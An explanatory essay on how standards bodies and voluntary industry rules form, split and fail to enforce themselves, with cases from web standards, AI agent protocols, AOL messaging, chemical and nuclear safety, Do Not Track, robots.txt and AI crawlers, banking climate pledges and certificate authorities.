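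Microsoft had stayed out of WHATWG, partly because the group had no patent policy. It joined the group's leadership in 2017, when WHATWG adopted one, which put all the main browser makers in the same forum. In May 2019 the W3C, which the browser makers had left, gave up control of the content of HTML. It agreed to stop publishing its own version and to review and endorse the text that WHATWG maintained.

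An AI agent is a system that carries out tasks by using other software. In November 2024 Anthropic published the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which connects AI models to outside tools and data. Google followed in April 2025 with Agent2Agent (A2A), which lets agents from different makers pass work to each other. IBM had a similar design, the Agent Communication Protocol. All three companies published specifications and code before looking for a neutral organization to host them, and none left a standards body to do this.

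The protocols consolidated faster than the earlier cases might suggest. OpenAI and Google both announced support for MCP in the spring of 2025, although their competitor Anthropic had written it. In June, Google gave A2A to the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts shared software projects, and IBM's protocol merged into A2A a few months later. In December 2025, Anthropic gave MCP to the Agentic AI Foundation, which it had founded with OpenAI and the payments company Block under the Linux Foundation. MCP and A2A then had the same parent organisation but remained separate projects.

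Google had presented A2A as a complement to MCP, so there was less to dispute. The protocols were also free to use, so a company could adopt a competitor's design without paying. The neutral foundation's contribution is harder to judge, since OpenAI and Google had supported MCP months before Anthropic donated it.

### Whether several bodies can coordinate better than one

Genschel (1997), in *How Fragmentation Can Improve Co-ordination*, argues that having many competing standards bodies is both stable and efficient under conditions common in international telecommunications. On this view, an industry with those conditions need not try to keep everyone in a single body. Leading economists had described standard setting as a natural monopoly, meaning work that one organisation can do more efficiently than several, but international telecommunications had many standards bodies, and their number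 showed no sign of falling.

van Wegberg (2003), in *The grand coalition versus competing coalitions*, explains how competition could help. A body that includes the whole industry has to reconcile more interests and gives more members the chance to stall. Smaller bodies can move faster, and the threat of losing the race discourages stalling. If one body finishes first, members of the slower body may adopt its standard, a point that van Wegberg takes from Genschel. The danger is that each body finishes with its own incompatible standard. But one large body cannot rule that out either, because its members may start selling incompatible products while they negotiate.

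OSI and TCP/IP fit Genschel's argument well. If ISO had controlled all work on computer networking, users would probably have waited longer for a common protocol. The early years of WHATWG also fit, because it developed a version of HTML that the W3C then adopted. After 2012, however, web developers had two official descriptions of the same language, and it is hard to see what they gained from the second. More recently, companies adopted agent protocols that competitors had developed outside any common body.

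The Unix wars fit much less well. Neither group adopted the other's version when it fell behind, and they came together only when threatened from outside. A Unix maker that adopted the rival version would have depended on its competitors, who controlled that version. Browser makers could use WHATWG's HTML without such dependence, and TCP/IP did not belong to a computer maker. Multiple standards bodies therefore seem to coordinate well when a member of one can easily adopt what another produces, but they are more likely to become opposing sides in the same dispute when adoption would give a competitor control.

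### The cost of a credible rival forum

Founding a standards body can cost very little, as WHATWG showed, but getting anyone to follow its standards is harder. *Governing the Anti-commons* (Simcoe, 2013) lists the presence of important firms, past success and an open process for reaching agreement among the sources of credibility. A new body has no past success, so it usually depends on its founders for credibility. Compaq, Intel, IBM and Microsoft were among the first sponsors of the USB connector, and Ericsson, Intel, IBM, Nokia and Toshiba founded the group behind Bluetooth. Other makers could see from the start that many devices would use these standards.

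An established body may also have advantages that members cannot take with them. Only accredited organisations can produce standards that ISO ratifies, and trade rules require governments to use international standards where possible when they regulate goods. An established body may also have a patent policy that protects everyone who uses its standards. WHATWG lacked such a policy for thirteen years. Some bodies benefit from members' expectations, as the International Telecommunication Union did with the V.90 modem standard.

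A rival forum can draw members away more easily when the standard concerns safety, because no network effects hold them in place. The new forum only has to satisfy the people who ask for evidence of safety. In Lerner and Tirole's model, users reject approval from an overly lenient body because a bad standard would harm them. That protection is weaker when the harm falls on other people. Simcoe (2010) suggests that in areas such as certification programmes and codes of conduct, the main problem may be forum shopping, competing standards or poor compliance rather than delay.

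A standards body's hold on its members depends largely on how easily a dissatisfied member can set up a credible rival forum. An outsider can estimate this before anyone leaves by counting the members a new body would need to be credible and checking what they would lose by leaving, such as legal recognition, patent protection or access to customers. If three or four firms account for most of the market and would lose little by leaving, the existing body will struggle to hold them to a rule they dislike.

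## How a dominant company splits or leaves a shared protocol

A company with most of the users may not want a common standard at all, whereas members of a standards body usually want one even if they disagree about which. Suppose one messaging network has 80 users and another has 20. If the networks connect, a newcomer to either can reach all 100 people. The larger network can then offer 20 more contacts, but it loses its 60-user lead over the smaller one.

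If newcomers value each contact at $1, a network with 60 more users than its rival can charge up to $60 more and still attract them. Once the two networks connect, newcomers can reach the same people through either one and have no reason to pay extra for the larger. Two networks of 50 users each would have no such advantage to lose, and connecting would double the number of contacts each could offer.

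### A model of refusal

*Connectivity in the Commercial Internet* (Crémer, Rey and Tirole, 1999) models this problem for internet backbones, the long-distance networks that carry data between smaller providers. Two backbones have existing customers under contract and compete for new ones. They first set the quality of the link between them. A link works only as well as its worse end, so the backbone that wants lower quality sets it for both. Each then chooses how many new customers to serve.

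Let *B* be the total number of existing customers, *D* the larger network's lead, *v* the value of each contact and *c* the cost of serving a customer. The quality of the link, *θ*, runs from 0 (no connection) to 1 (perfect). If the number of potential new customers is 1, each network signs up

½ × [ (2(1 − *c*) + *v*(1 + *θ*)*B*) / (3 − 2*v* − *θv*) ± (1 − *θ*)*vD* / (1 − 2*v* + *θv*) ]

of them, with a plus sign for the larger network and a minus sign for the smaller. The first fraction grows as the link improves, because a better-connected internet attracts more people to both networks. The second is the larger network's advantage, which disappears when the link is perfect.

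Suppose there are as many existing customers as potential new ones, the networks split the existing customers 80 to 20, *v* is 0.25, and *c* is 0.5. A network's profit from new customers is (1 − *v*) times the square of the number it signs up.

| | Perfect link | No link |
|---|---|---|
| New customers joining the larger network | 33% | 40% |
| New customers joining the smaller network | 33% | 10% |
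| Larger network's profit | 0.083 | 0.120 |
| Smaller network's profit | 0.083 | 0.008 |

Without a link, fewer people join either network, but the larger company earns 44 per cent more. With these figures, it prefers to disconnect whenever it has more than two-thirds of existing customers. Stronger network effects lower that threshold, so companies may be least likely to connect their networks when users would gain most from it.

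The smaller network could pay for a connection, since it gains about twice as much from the link as the larger one loses. Crémer and colleagues accept that such deals are possible if the networks can write a contract on quality and check that both keep it. They doubt that customers could solve the problem by joining both networks. If many people belong to both, a poor link drives away fewer customers, so the larger network has even less reason to maintain it.

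Among four equal networks, none gains by degrading its link with a rival. It would lose ground to the other two networks, which would still have good connections, and gain no advantage over the rival it targeted. If two of the four merge, the combined network still has no reason to degrade its links with both remaining rivals, but it may profit from degrading its link with only one. *Interconnection Incentives of a Large Network Facing Multiple Rivals* extends the analysis to any number of rivals and finds that degradation pays only if the largest network has more than half of existing customers, and not always then. Degradation may even drive customers away from the largest network.

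In 1998, WorldCom and MCI, which each owned one of the four largest internet backbones, planned to merge. US and European authorities made them sell about half of their internet assets first, so nobody found out whether the merged company would have degraded its links to other backbones. Crémer, Rey and Tirole had advised GTE, a competing backbone owner, on the merger. Their model assumes that contracts hold existing customers more firmly than they really do, but they argue that relaxing this assumption would not change the main result.

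### AOL blocks its rivals

When a smaller company tries to connect without permission, the result is a contested fork. Simcoe and Watson compare this to matching pennies, a game in which one player wins if two coins match and the other wins if they differ. Suppose the larger company can use either of two login procedures, and its rival has to guess which. If the rival guesses correctly, messages get through, and the rival gains what the larger company loses. No pair of choices is stable, because the loser would always rather switch. Each side does best by choosing at random, so the connection works half the time and users can't rely on it.

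AOL dominated instant messaging in the United States in the late 1990s. It had published the protocol for its Instant Messenger (AIM), so connecting to it was not technically hard, but when rivals tried in 1999, AOL repeatedly blocked them. The IETF was trying to agree on a common messaging protocol at the time, and AOL said it supported the effort. According to one competitor, AOL sent eight of the thousands of emails that industry members exchanged about it between August 1999 and October 2000. The IETF then suspended the work for lack of consensus.

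AOL's planned merger with the media company Time Warner gave the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) a chance to intervene. AOL said it was protecting its customers' privacy and security. The FCC found this unconvincing because AOL gave no details, and Microsoft and Yahoo, which also had reputations to protect, did not raise the same objection. AOL also pointed out that people could use several messengers at once. The FCC replied that these users would have to maintain separate accounts and contact lists, and still couldn't hold a three-way conversation unless everybody used the same service.

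The FCC approved the merger in January 2001 with a narrow condition. AOL could continue its text service, but it could not offer new streaming-video features through its messengers on its own broadband network. To lift this restriction, AOL had to adopt a public standard for connecting servers, sign a contract with one significant competitor and then two more within 180 days, or show that circumstances had changed enough to make the condition unnecessary.

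AOL took the last route. The FCC's *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2003) removed the condition that August, citing figures that showed AOL's share of users falling from 100 per cent in June 1999 to 58.5 per cent in February 2003. Its smaller rivals were growing faster, which would be unlikely if network effects were giving AOL control of the market. But most of the decline came before the condition took effect, with AOL's share already down to 61.5 per cent in December 2000. Two dissenting commissioners thought the later fall was too small to justify removing the condition.

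The condition therefore did little to make competing messengers work together. InternetNews' *Former FCC Officials Oppose AOL TW Petition* reported that AOL's messengers still did not work with those of its rivals when AOL asked the FCC to lift the condition. Meanwhile, Microsoft and Yahoo were offering video chat, which the condition prevented AOL from doing. The FCC had banned a future product instead of requiring a connection, which gave AOL a reason to open up but allowed it to wait.

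Microsoft and Yahoo also do not fit the theory well. They had 22 and 19 per cent of users, so connecting their services should have helped both compete against AOL, yet they did not do so until 2006. AOL's size can explain why it refused to connect, but smaller companies may also stay apart, perhaps because each hopes to become the leader.

### From adoption to closure

AOL owned its protocol from the start, but a company can reach a similar position with an open protocol that nobody owns. It adopts the protocol while it is small, then adds features that work only in its own products. Once enough users depend on those features, it restricts or drops its connection to other products. Critics of Microsoft call this sequence "embrace, extend and extinguish".

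A company can sincerely support an open protocol while it is small and oppose it once it is dominant, without having planned the reversal or changed its aims. When it has 20 users and another network has 80, connecting the two lets its users reach 80 more people and removes the disadvantage of being smaller. If it grows to 80 users and the other network shrinks to 20, connecting removes the advantage of being larger.

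In 1996 Microsoft's browser, Internet Explorer, had about 3 per cent of users, and Netscape's Navigator was well ahead. Microsoft supported HTML because a browser that could not read existing pages would have been useless. Both companies then added their own features to attract web developers. Sites began to carry labels such as "Best Viewed With Internet Explorer", and many developers wrote separate versions of their pages for each browser. Microsoft also included Internet Explorer free with Windows, which was a major reason its share rose to about 90 per cent by the early 2000s.

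Java, a programming language from Sun Microsystems, was a more direct threat. A Java program could in principle run on any operating system, so if developers wrote mainly in Java, customers would have less reason to buy Windows. Microsoft licensed Java and produced a version with extra features that worked only on Windows. Sun accused Microsoft of deliberately breaking Java's portability in violation of their contract. Simcoe and Watson put the eventual settlement at $2 billion, though the 2004 agreement also covered patents and wider antitrust claims.

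Both standards survived. Netscape released its browser's source code in 1998 under a licence that let others build on it if they shared their changes to that code. Firefox, which grew out of it, began to win users back around 2004. A company can still extend a shared product under such a licence, but competitors can copy the extension, so the company will find it much harder to drive them out that way. The licence does not bind a company that writes its own software from scratch, as browser makers can do with HTML.

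Google launched its instant messaging service, Google Talk, in August 2005, long after AOL, Microsoft and Yahoo had launched theirs. It used XMPP, an open protocol that supports federation, in which organisations run their own servers and exchange messages, as they do with email. In January 2006 Google let other XMPP servers connect to its own, so a person with an account at a university or a small provider could write to Google's users without joining Google.

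In May 2013 Google introduced Hangouts to replace Google Talk. Hangouts did not exchange messages with outside servers. By then Google had hundreds of millions of Gmail users and owned Android, the leading phone operating system. People on independent XMPP servers could no longer message friends who switched from Google Talk to Hangouts.

The timing fits the sequence, but Google had another explanation. Larry Page, then its chief executive, complained that week that Microsoft had connected its own service to Google's without allowing the reverse. A closed rival can benefit from an open server in this way, and few of the large messaging companies had opened theirs. Closing the network also did not bring Google lasting dominance, and it shut Hangouts down in 2022. The case is stronger evidence that a company can lose interest in an open protocol than that it benefits from abandoning one.

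### In defence of closed protocols

Companies have reasons to control a protocol besides keeping rivals out. Simcoe and Watson note that profits from proprietary features could pay for further innovation. They add that competitors may be inclined to complain of a "fork" whenever a successful product contains technology they want to use. Browsers improved quickly while Microsoft and Netscape were adding incompatible features.

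Moxie Marlinspike, the founder of the encrypted messenger Signal, argued in 2016 that federated services struggle to change, because a new feature does not work reliably until everyone else's software supports it. Most email still lacks end-to-end encryption, which lets only the sender and recipient read a message. WhatsApp, which controls its own network, had added it for more than a billion users by April 2016. He also thought that closed services had less hold on people than before, because a phone's address book already lists a user's contacts, so moving to another messenger no longer means rebuilding the list.

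Open protocols can change, however. In 2015 developers adapted Signal's encryption method for XMPP and published it as an extension called OMEMO. But each maker of an XMPP app had to decide whether and when to add it, so users could not assume that a friend's app supported it. This partly answers Marlinspike, since federation did not stop the improvement, though it slowed its spread.

A stronger reply is that central control lets the owner make any change quickly, including one that shuts out competitors. Marlinspike's argument explains why Signal, a non-profit service, might refuse to federate, but it does not show that a dominant company refuses for the same reason. A company can also sometimes add new features quickly without ending interoperability for the old ones. AOL could have exchanged plain text with its rivals while reserving its newer features for its own users. This is harder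 with encryption, because connecting to a less secure service can expose both people's messages.

### Compulsory connection in Europe

The European Union has tried to enforce interoperability by law. Its Digital Markets Act requires Meta to connect WhatsApp with competing messengers free of charge if they ask. Those messengers must serve users in the EU, use end-to-end encryption and go through Meta's approval process. The obligations took effect in March 2024.

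WhatsApp launched its first outside connections on 14 November 2025, with two small apps, BirdyChat and Haiket. Meta said in *Messaging Interoperability* (2025) that this had taken more than three years of work with European messaging services and the European Commission. Only users who turned the feature on could exchange text, images, voice messages, videos and files. When BirdyChat later opened to the public, its waiting list had 50,000 people, according to PPC Land's *BirdyChat opens to 50k waitlist with WhatsApp interoperability in Europe*.

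Group chats followed on 4 December 2026, with BirdyChat (now Balsio) as the only partner. Balsio limits mixed groups to 20 people, according to GeekRadar's *WhatsApp opens group chats to Balsio in Europe. Here's what members share* (2026). After 33 months, Meta had named only two partners, neither of them a major rival (Stan, *WhatsApp users in Europe can now join group chats from another app*, 2026).

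This achieved more than the FCC's condition, because people on different messengers can now talk to each other. But the law can compel only the large company. Signal and Threema, two encrypted messengers much smaller than WhatsApp, said in 2024 that they would not connect because doing so would weaken their privacy protections. Users also have little reason to turn on a feature that reaches so few people, and while few users have it on, rivals have little reason to support it.

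Meta has little to gain from making the feature popular, and in the model of Crémer and colleagues, the less willing side determines the quality of the link. This could explain some of the delay. But encryption between two independent apps is also hard to build, and the slow rollout alone is not enough to tell how much each cause contributed.

Similar disputes have begun over AI. On 9 June 2026 the European Commission ordered Meta to give competing AI chatbots free access to WhatsApp within five working days, while the Commission's antitrust investigation continued. The Straits Times (2026) reported in *EU orders Meta to open WhatsApp to rival AI chatbots for free* that Meta called the order "regulatory overreach" and planned to appeal. Chatbot companies want access to WhatsApp's users rather than a connection between two messaging networks, but they too depend on a company that offers a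 competing product.

### The strongest party's interest in compatibility

How long a shared protocol lasts depends heavily on whether the strongest party gains or loses by staying compatible. An outsider can start to judge this by looking at that party's share of users. If it has more users than all the others combined, its support for the protocol is at risk, as in the 80-and-20 example. If several parties are of similar size, each has more to lose by cutting itself off, but they still may not connect, as with Microsoft and Yahoo.

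Estimates of what a dominant company would gain or lose by leaving a shared protocol need updating as the companies involved grow, since Google's position in 2013 was very different from its position in 2005. New features that work only in the leader's products are an early warning that it may leave, especially if it refuses to publish them or license them to competitors. A leading AI developer that follows a common safety rule has no comparable user network to protect, but it may still fear losing its lead. In both cases, the leader's current incentives are better evidence of whether it will stay than its past support.

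## Why voluntary safety rules do not enforce themselves

A dominant company may want to leave a shared protocol because of the company's size, but a safety standard gives every member a reason to leave, whatever its size. A company that stops complying saves the cost of compliance and still benefits from its competitors' care.

Suppose six chemical makers are considering a measure that prevents accidents. Adopting it costs a company 3. Each adoption is worth 1 to every company, including the adopter, because fewer accidents mean less public anger and fewer calls for new laws.

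| Companies that comply | Each complying company earns | Each other company earns |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0 |
| One | −2 | 1 |
| Four | 1 | 4 |
| Five | 2 | 5 |
| All six | 3 | – |

If all six comply, each earns 3. A company that then drops out earns 5, since it still gets 1 from each of the other five and pays nothing. A company that complies alone loses 2. Whatever the others do, a company that drops the measure saves 3 and loses only 1, so each does best by not complying, and all six earn nothing.

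More generally, suppose each of *n* companies gains *b* whenever any one of them adopts a safety measure, and the adopter bears a cost *c*. The group gains from each adoption if *nb* exceeds *c*, but a company acting alone adopts the measure only if *b* exceeds *c*. When *c* lies between *b* and *nb*, all the companies want the rule to hold, but none has a reason to follow it. In the game with Red, Green and Blue, by contrast, a player loses money by leaving the common standard. With six players instead of three, a player who switches to its own favourite earns $5 instead of $12.

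It can help that companies deal with each other year after year. Suppose the other five threaten to drop the measure for good if the sixth does. The sixth then compares 3 a year indefinitely with 5 a year until the others notice. At a discount rate of 10 per cent a year, it will comply if they would notice within nine years. But carrying out the threat would mean more accidents at five companies to punish one, and the sixth may doubt that they would do it. The threat is even less believable in an association with 160 members and one minor offender.

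A penalty that falls only on the violator is more practical. Any loss greater than 2 would make compliance worthwhile, but if inspectors catch one breach in four, the penalty has to exceed 8.

### Voluntary programmes as clubs

Companies join voluntary safety programmes, often for their reputation. Potoski and Prakash's *Green Clubs and Voluntary Governance* (2005) describes such programmes as clubs. A club's benefits are non-rival, meaning one member can enjoy them without using them up, but the club can withhold them from outsiders. For example, a club can take away a badge that reassures customers, whereas nobody can stop a polluter from breathing cleaner air, which is also non-rival.

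Suppose a badge is worth 4 to each company that carries it. With all six companies complying, each now earns 7. A company that stops complying and loses the badge earns 5, so it has no reason to stop. If it stops complying but keeps the badge, it earns 9. In this example, the club has to catch and expel cheats more than half the time for cheating to earn less on average than complying.

A badge may also attract the wrong companies, a problem economists call adverse selection. For example, three companies might have safety scores of 9, 6 and 3, and customers might give every member credit for the average, which is 6. The best company does better outside if it can prove its record some other way. Once it leaves, the average falls to 4.5 and the middle company has the same reason to leave, so only the worst company remains. A related problem, moral hazard, arises when a company makes less effort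 after joining because the badge protects it from criticism.

Stricter rules would keep careless companies out but also deter others from joining. Coglianese and Nash, in *Government Clubs*, treat this tension between attracting members and upholding standards as common to all clubs. The size of a club can cause problems even when every member complies. Van 't Veld and Kotchen (2010), in *Green Clubs*, model a form of crowding in which members may prefer a small club while the public would gain from a large one.

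Many clubs also can't restrict all their benefits to members. A trade association's lobbying helps the whole industry, as Nash points out in a study of environmental codes, so companies can enjoy much of what it achieves without joining.

### Responsible Care

The US Chemical Manufacturers Association started its Responsible Care programme in October 1989. Over the previous decade, the share of Americans with a favourable view of the industry had fallen from 30 to 14 per cent. A leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, had killed thousands of people in 1984. In industry polls, only people who lived within a few miles of a plant distinguished one chemical company from another, so each company suffered for the others' accidents.

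Every member of the association had to adopt ten principles and six codes, which together contained more than 100 management practices. The codes required companies to work on reducing waste but did not specify by how much. Each company assessed its own progress once a year, and its chief executive signed the result, but no outsider had to check it. The association could expel a company that persistently ignored the programme, but it never did so in the programme's first decade. One board member described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". Enforcement was weak partly because antitrust law limits how far competitors can punish one another.

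King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, tested whether the programme reduced pollution. They used the toxic emissions reports that US factories must file with the government, covering 3,606 facilities and about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. About 130 of the companies belonged to the programme in 1990, and 160 by 1996. King and Lenox weighted each chemical by its danger, so a pound of arsenic counted 5,000 times as much as a pound of isopropyl alcohol. They compared each facility's emissions with the amount expected for its size and product.

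Companies with more to lose from the industry's poor reputation were more likely to be members. Members were larger, more focused on chemicals and better known. King and Lenox measured how well known companies were by asking business students whether they recognised the names. Members also polluted more than other companies in the same line of business, as adverse selection would predict. But the membership did not get worse after 1990, because dirty companies did not rush to join and clean ones did not leave.

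Members did not reduce their emissions faster than other companies, and in the simpler comparisons they improved more slowly. This difference was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox compared each company only with itself, but that test depends on the few companies that joined or left after 1990. Emissions across the industry fell by nearly half over the decade. Non-members cut emissions faster after the programme began, while members continued at about their earlier pace.

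The evidence that Responsible Care failed to speed up improvement is stronger than the evidence that it slowed members' progress. Members may have reported their emissions more carefully, which would make them look dirtier. They may also have made the easy reductions before 1990. The study measured only toxic emissions, so the programme could have reduced worker injuries or improved transport safety without affecting the results.

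Another voluntary programme, the international environmental management standard ISO 14001, did better. A company needs an outside auditor to certify that it complies. Potoski and Prakash studied about 3,700 US facilities and found that joining improved their compliance with government regulations. The two studies measured different things, so they can't show that auditing made the difference. By 2002 the chemical industry had replaced its original codes and added a compulsory security programme that also had outside verification, according to the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002).

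### Do Not Track

Do Not Track was a browser setting that asked websites not to follow a user's activity across sites. The US Federal Trade Commission endorsed the idea in December 2010, and Mozilla added the setting to Firefox in 2011. In February 2012 the main American advertising groups promised to honour such requests by the end of the year. A W3C working group tried to agree on what honouring them would involve, especially whether a site could keep collecting data if it stopped using the data to choose advertisements.

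That May, Microsoft said it would turn on the setting by default in the next version of Internet Explorer. Advertisers objected that a default did not express the user's choice, and many refused to honour it. They had a point, but their incentives had also changed, because obeying every user of a major browser could have cost them far more than obeying the few who had found an obscure setting. The advertisers' alliance left the W3C group in 2013. Yahoo, which had honoured the signal, stopped in 2014, and the W3C closed the group in January 2019.

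A website that obeyed a browser's request not to track users gave up advertising revenue that competitors could keep by ignoring it. Users usually could not tell which sites had obeyed. Browser makers could have blocked the trackers instead of sending requests, and Apple and Mozilla later blocked many tracking cookies.

A newer signal, Global Privacy Control, sends a similar request and has fared better in California, where state law requires many businesses to treat it as a valid request not to sell the user's personal data. In August 2022 the cosmetics retailer Sephora paid $1.2 million to settle claims by the state's attorney general that it had, among other things, ignored the signal. We can't infer from one settlement how many businesses comply, but those that ignore the signal now risk a financial penalty.

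### Robots.txt and AI crawlers

Robots.txt is a file in which a website lists the pages that automated visitors, or crawlers, should not fetch. The software engineer Martijn Koster proposed it in 1994, and the main search engines generally followed it. The search engines had good reason to cooperate, since websites supplied the pages they indexed and got readers in return.

AI companies copy web pages to train their models and answer users' questions, but they send few readers back. Google sends websites more than 678 human visitors for every one who arrives from an AI application, according to TollBit data reported in Digiday's *In Graphic Detail*. Website owners responded by restricting access. The proposal *terms.txt* (2026) cites a survey of large training datasets, which found that the share of text restricted for AI crawlers rose from almost none in April 2023 to more than 5 per cent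 in April 2024. For the most actively maintained sites, it rose to more than a quarter.

Many AI crawlers fetched pages that websites had disallowed in robots.txt. TollBit's *State of the AI Bots* (2025) found that 13 per cent of AI bots' requests violated robots.txt in the second quarter of 2025, about four times an earlier share. Digiday reported that the share was 30 per cent in the last quarter of that year, and 42 per cent for ChatGPT-User, which fetches pages when somebody asks ChatGPT a question.

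A later TollBit report, covering the first half of 2026, found that about 15 per cent of the page-fetching bots it identified in Europe had reached forbidden pages, according to PPC Land's *15% of AI page fetchers in Europe reached disallowed URLs, TollBit finds* (2026). The earlier figures counted requests, whereas this one counted bots, and only in Europe, so it does not show that compliance improved.

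TollBit sells tools for monitoring bots and charging them for access, so it benefits if publishers think the problem is serious. Academic findings are more mixed. *Is Misinformation More Open?* (2025) cites one study that found the major AI crawlers generally respected robots.txt and another that found moderate compliance. Measured compliance also depends on what counts as a crawler.

In December 2025 OpenAI removed from its documentation the statement that ChatGPT-User, the bot that fetches pages at a user's request, follows robots.txt. The documentation now says the rules may not apply because a person has asked for the page. Perplexity, which makes an AI search engine, takes the same position, while Anthropic says all three of its bots obey the file. OpenAI's distinction has some logic, since an ordinary browser doesn't consult robots.txt either. But it dilutes the standard by exempting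 a growing share of AI traffic from a rule that OpenAI still says its training crawler follows.

Some breaches are harder to defend. In August 2025 the internet services company Cloudflare documented Perplexity using undeclared crawlers to fetch pages from sites that had blocked its declared crawler.

Cloudflare handles traffic for more than 20 per cent of web domains, so it can refuse a crawler's requests instead of asking it to stay away. For domains joining from 15 September 2026, it set its defaults to block both training crawlers and bots like ChatGPT-User on pages with advertisements. Blocking can also hurt the website. PPC Land cites a study by researchers at Rutgers and Wharton, in which news publishers that blocked AI crawlers through robots.txt lost about 7 per cent of their weekly traffic within six weeks.

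### The Net-Zero Banking Alliance

The Net-Zero Banking Alliance began in April 2021 with 43 banks and United Nations backing. Members promised to align the emissions they financed with a path to net zero by 2050. Each had to set its first targets within 18 months and have an outside body check its targets within four years. By 2023 the alliance had 138 members, which held more than 40 per cent of the world's banking assets.

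Although the Net-Zero Banking Alliance had stricter rules than most climate initiatives for banks, its penalties were weak. Sastry, Verner and Marques-Ibanez's *Business as usual* (2024) notes that the alliance could remove a bank for failing to report its progress, but found no clear penalty for missing a target. Members could also leave whenever they wanted (Commerce Commission, *ComCom finds no evidence of cartel behaviour in banks’ involvement in Net-Zero*, 2025).

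The study by Sastry and colleagues used confidential European Central Bank records covering 331 banking groups, of which 34 had joined. Members had average assets of €446 billion, against about €30 billion for the others. Mining, which includes coal, oil and gas, made up 1.39 per cent of members' worldwide lending, against 0.47 per cent for the others. After joining, members' average score for environmental, social and governance performance rose by 0.6 on a ten-point scale.

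Member banks cut lending by about 20 per cent to the industries they had targeted, which a bank could have cited as evidence that it was keeping its promise. But Sastry and colleagues found no extra reduction when they compared members with other banks, and could rule out one larger than 2.6 per cent. Borrowers from member banks were no more likely to set climate targets of their own. The National Bureau of Economic Research version of the paper, *Business as Usual* (2024), also found no increase in members' lending to renewable energy projects.

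The measured period was short for a promise about 2050, and some banks argued that helping polluting companies change would do more good than refusing to lend to them. Still, banks gained the reputational benefit soon after joining, well before anyone could tell whether their lending had changed.

Membership then became a political liability. US banks had threatened to leave over legal risks as early as 2022. Reuters (2025) reported that Republican US politicians had accused the alliance of breaking antitrust law, and that Goldman Sachs left on 6 December 2024, soon followed by four other large American banks. JPMorgan left in January, and five leading Canadian banks followed soon afterwards.

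In April 2025 the remaining members of the Net Zero Banking Alliance voted to drop mandatory targets, according to Global Trade Review's *Net Zero Banking Alliance backpedals on climate goals*. Triodos, a Dutch bank that specialises in sustainable lending, announced its departure the same day. In August, despite the weaker rules, the alliance's steering group proposed ending membership (UNEP FI, 2025) and offering its guidance to any bank that wanted it. Members agreed, and the alliance closed immediately in October, according to Reuters' *UN-backed net-zero banking alliance ceases operations* (2025).

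Free riding helps explain why joining made so little difference to lending, but not why the banks left when American politics changed. New Zealand's Commerce Commission found no evidence that the five banks it investigated had coordinated illegally, though this could not settle a dispute under American law. Most of the departing banks appeared to keep their own net-zero pledges, according to Trellis' *With the NZBA in limbo, banks risk zombie net zero targets*. By leaving, they avoided the political disadvantages of membership and lost little.

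### Nuclear operators that police each other

American nuclear operators have kept their safety programme together for much longer. A reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down in March 1979, and later that year the companies that ran nuclear plants founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) on the advice of a presidential panel. Every US utility with a nuclear plant is a member, according to the Society of Environmental Journalists' *A Critical Moment For The Nuclear Safety Policeman*.

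INPO inspects each plant with teams that include experienced people on loan from other operators. Slides by James Ellis, a former head of INPO, list several ways it holds members to account, including numerical grades, pressure from the rest of the industry and insurance rates. INPO keeps its assessments confidential, which may make operators more willing to discuss mistakes.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, a government agency, can order a plant to close. By the time of King and Lenox's study, INPO had twice shared its assessment of a plant with the commission, which ordered a shutdown in one of those cases. Joseph Rees, whose book *Hostages of Each Other* describes the industry's transformation after Three Mile Island, called the commission a "regulatory gorilla in the closet".

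Insurance gives reactor owners a more direct reason to care about other companies' plants. Under the Price-Anderson Act, if the damage from an accident exceeds the plant's own insurance, all reactor owners must contribute to the compensation. In *Why is INPO far more effective than*, the blogger Jack Devanney argues that INPO is far more effective than the regulator and calls this shared liability a "suicide pact". He adds that a US plant outside INPO would find it almost impossible to get insurance, which, if true, makes membership close to mandatory in practice.

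INPO's record is good, but it is hard to say how much of that is due to INPO. The government also tightened its rules after Three Mile Island, and a well-run plant makes more money. INPO's inspections have also missed serious problems. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio discovered that acid had eaten almost all the way through the top of the reactor vessel.

Camacho (2026) reported in *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* that several companies developing new reactors are reluctant to join the arrangement. Existing members are mostly established utilities, and regulation has limited competition among them. Start-ups racing to build their first reactors may be less willing to accept the costs of membership.

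### Browsers and certificate authorities

When a browser connects securely to a bank's website, it needs to know that the site belongs to the bank. Companies called certificate authorities check who controls a site and issue a digital certificate to confirm it. Careful checks cost these companies money, but a careless check mainly harms the site and its visitors. One careless authority can also endanger sites that use other authorities, because a false certificate from any trusted authority can help an attacker impersonate them.

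The makers of the main browsers and operating systems, including Google, Apple, Mozilla and Microsoft, decide which certificate authorities their products trust. Visitors to a site with an untrusted certificate see a warning, and few customers will pay for a certificate that produces one. These companies are therefore gatekeepers, able to shut an authority out of the market if it breaks a rule.

In 2011 an attacker broke into DigiNotar, a Dutch certificate authority, and issued false certificates for Google and other sites. Somebody used them to spy on internet users in Iran. Browser makers stopped trusting DigiNotar, and it went bankrupt within weeks.

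Expelling a large authority is harder. When Google concluded in 2017 that Symantec had not properly supervised its partners, Symantec had issued roughly a third of the web's certificates. Cutting it off at once would have produced warnings on many legitimate sites, and users might have blamed the browser. Google instead withdrew trust in stages, ending in October 2018, and Symantec sold its certificate business to a competitor. In 2024 Google announced that Chrome would stop trusting new certificates from Entrust, another long-established authority, after a series of compliance failures.

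Browser makers can detect many breaches before anyone uses a false certificate. Since 2018 Chrome has required certificate authorities to record new certificates in public logs, where site owners and researchers can look for mistakes. An authority gains little by leaving a certificate out of the logs, because Chrome will reject that certificate.

The gatekeepers don't always need agreement to enforce a rule. In 2019 the CA/Browser Forum, a standards body for browser makers and certificate authorities, voted on limiting certificates to about thirteen months. The browser makers supported the limit, but most authorities opposed it and the proposal failed. Apple then announced that its products would reject longer-lasting certificates from September 2020, and the authorities complied. This power is dangerous because a browser maker could also use it to impose rules that suit its own business.

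### Other explanations

The threat of regulation often helps start voluntary programmes, and it is one alternative explanation for why some last. Chemical companies hoped to avoid new laws, and advertisers made their promise on Do Not Track while the government was considering privacy rules. But a new law would apply to careful and careless companies alike, so avoiding it is another shared benefit that a company can free ride on. *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities* (Lenox, 2004) similarly notes that the costs of failed self-regulation often fall on the whole industry.

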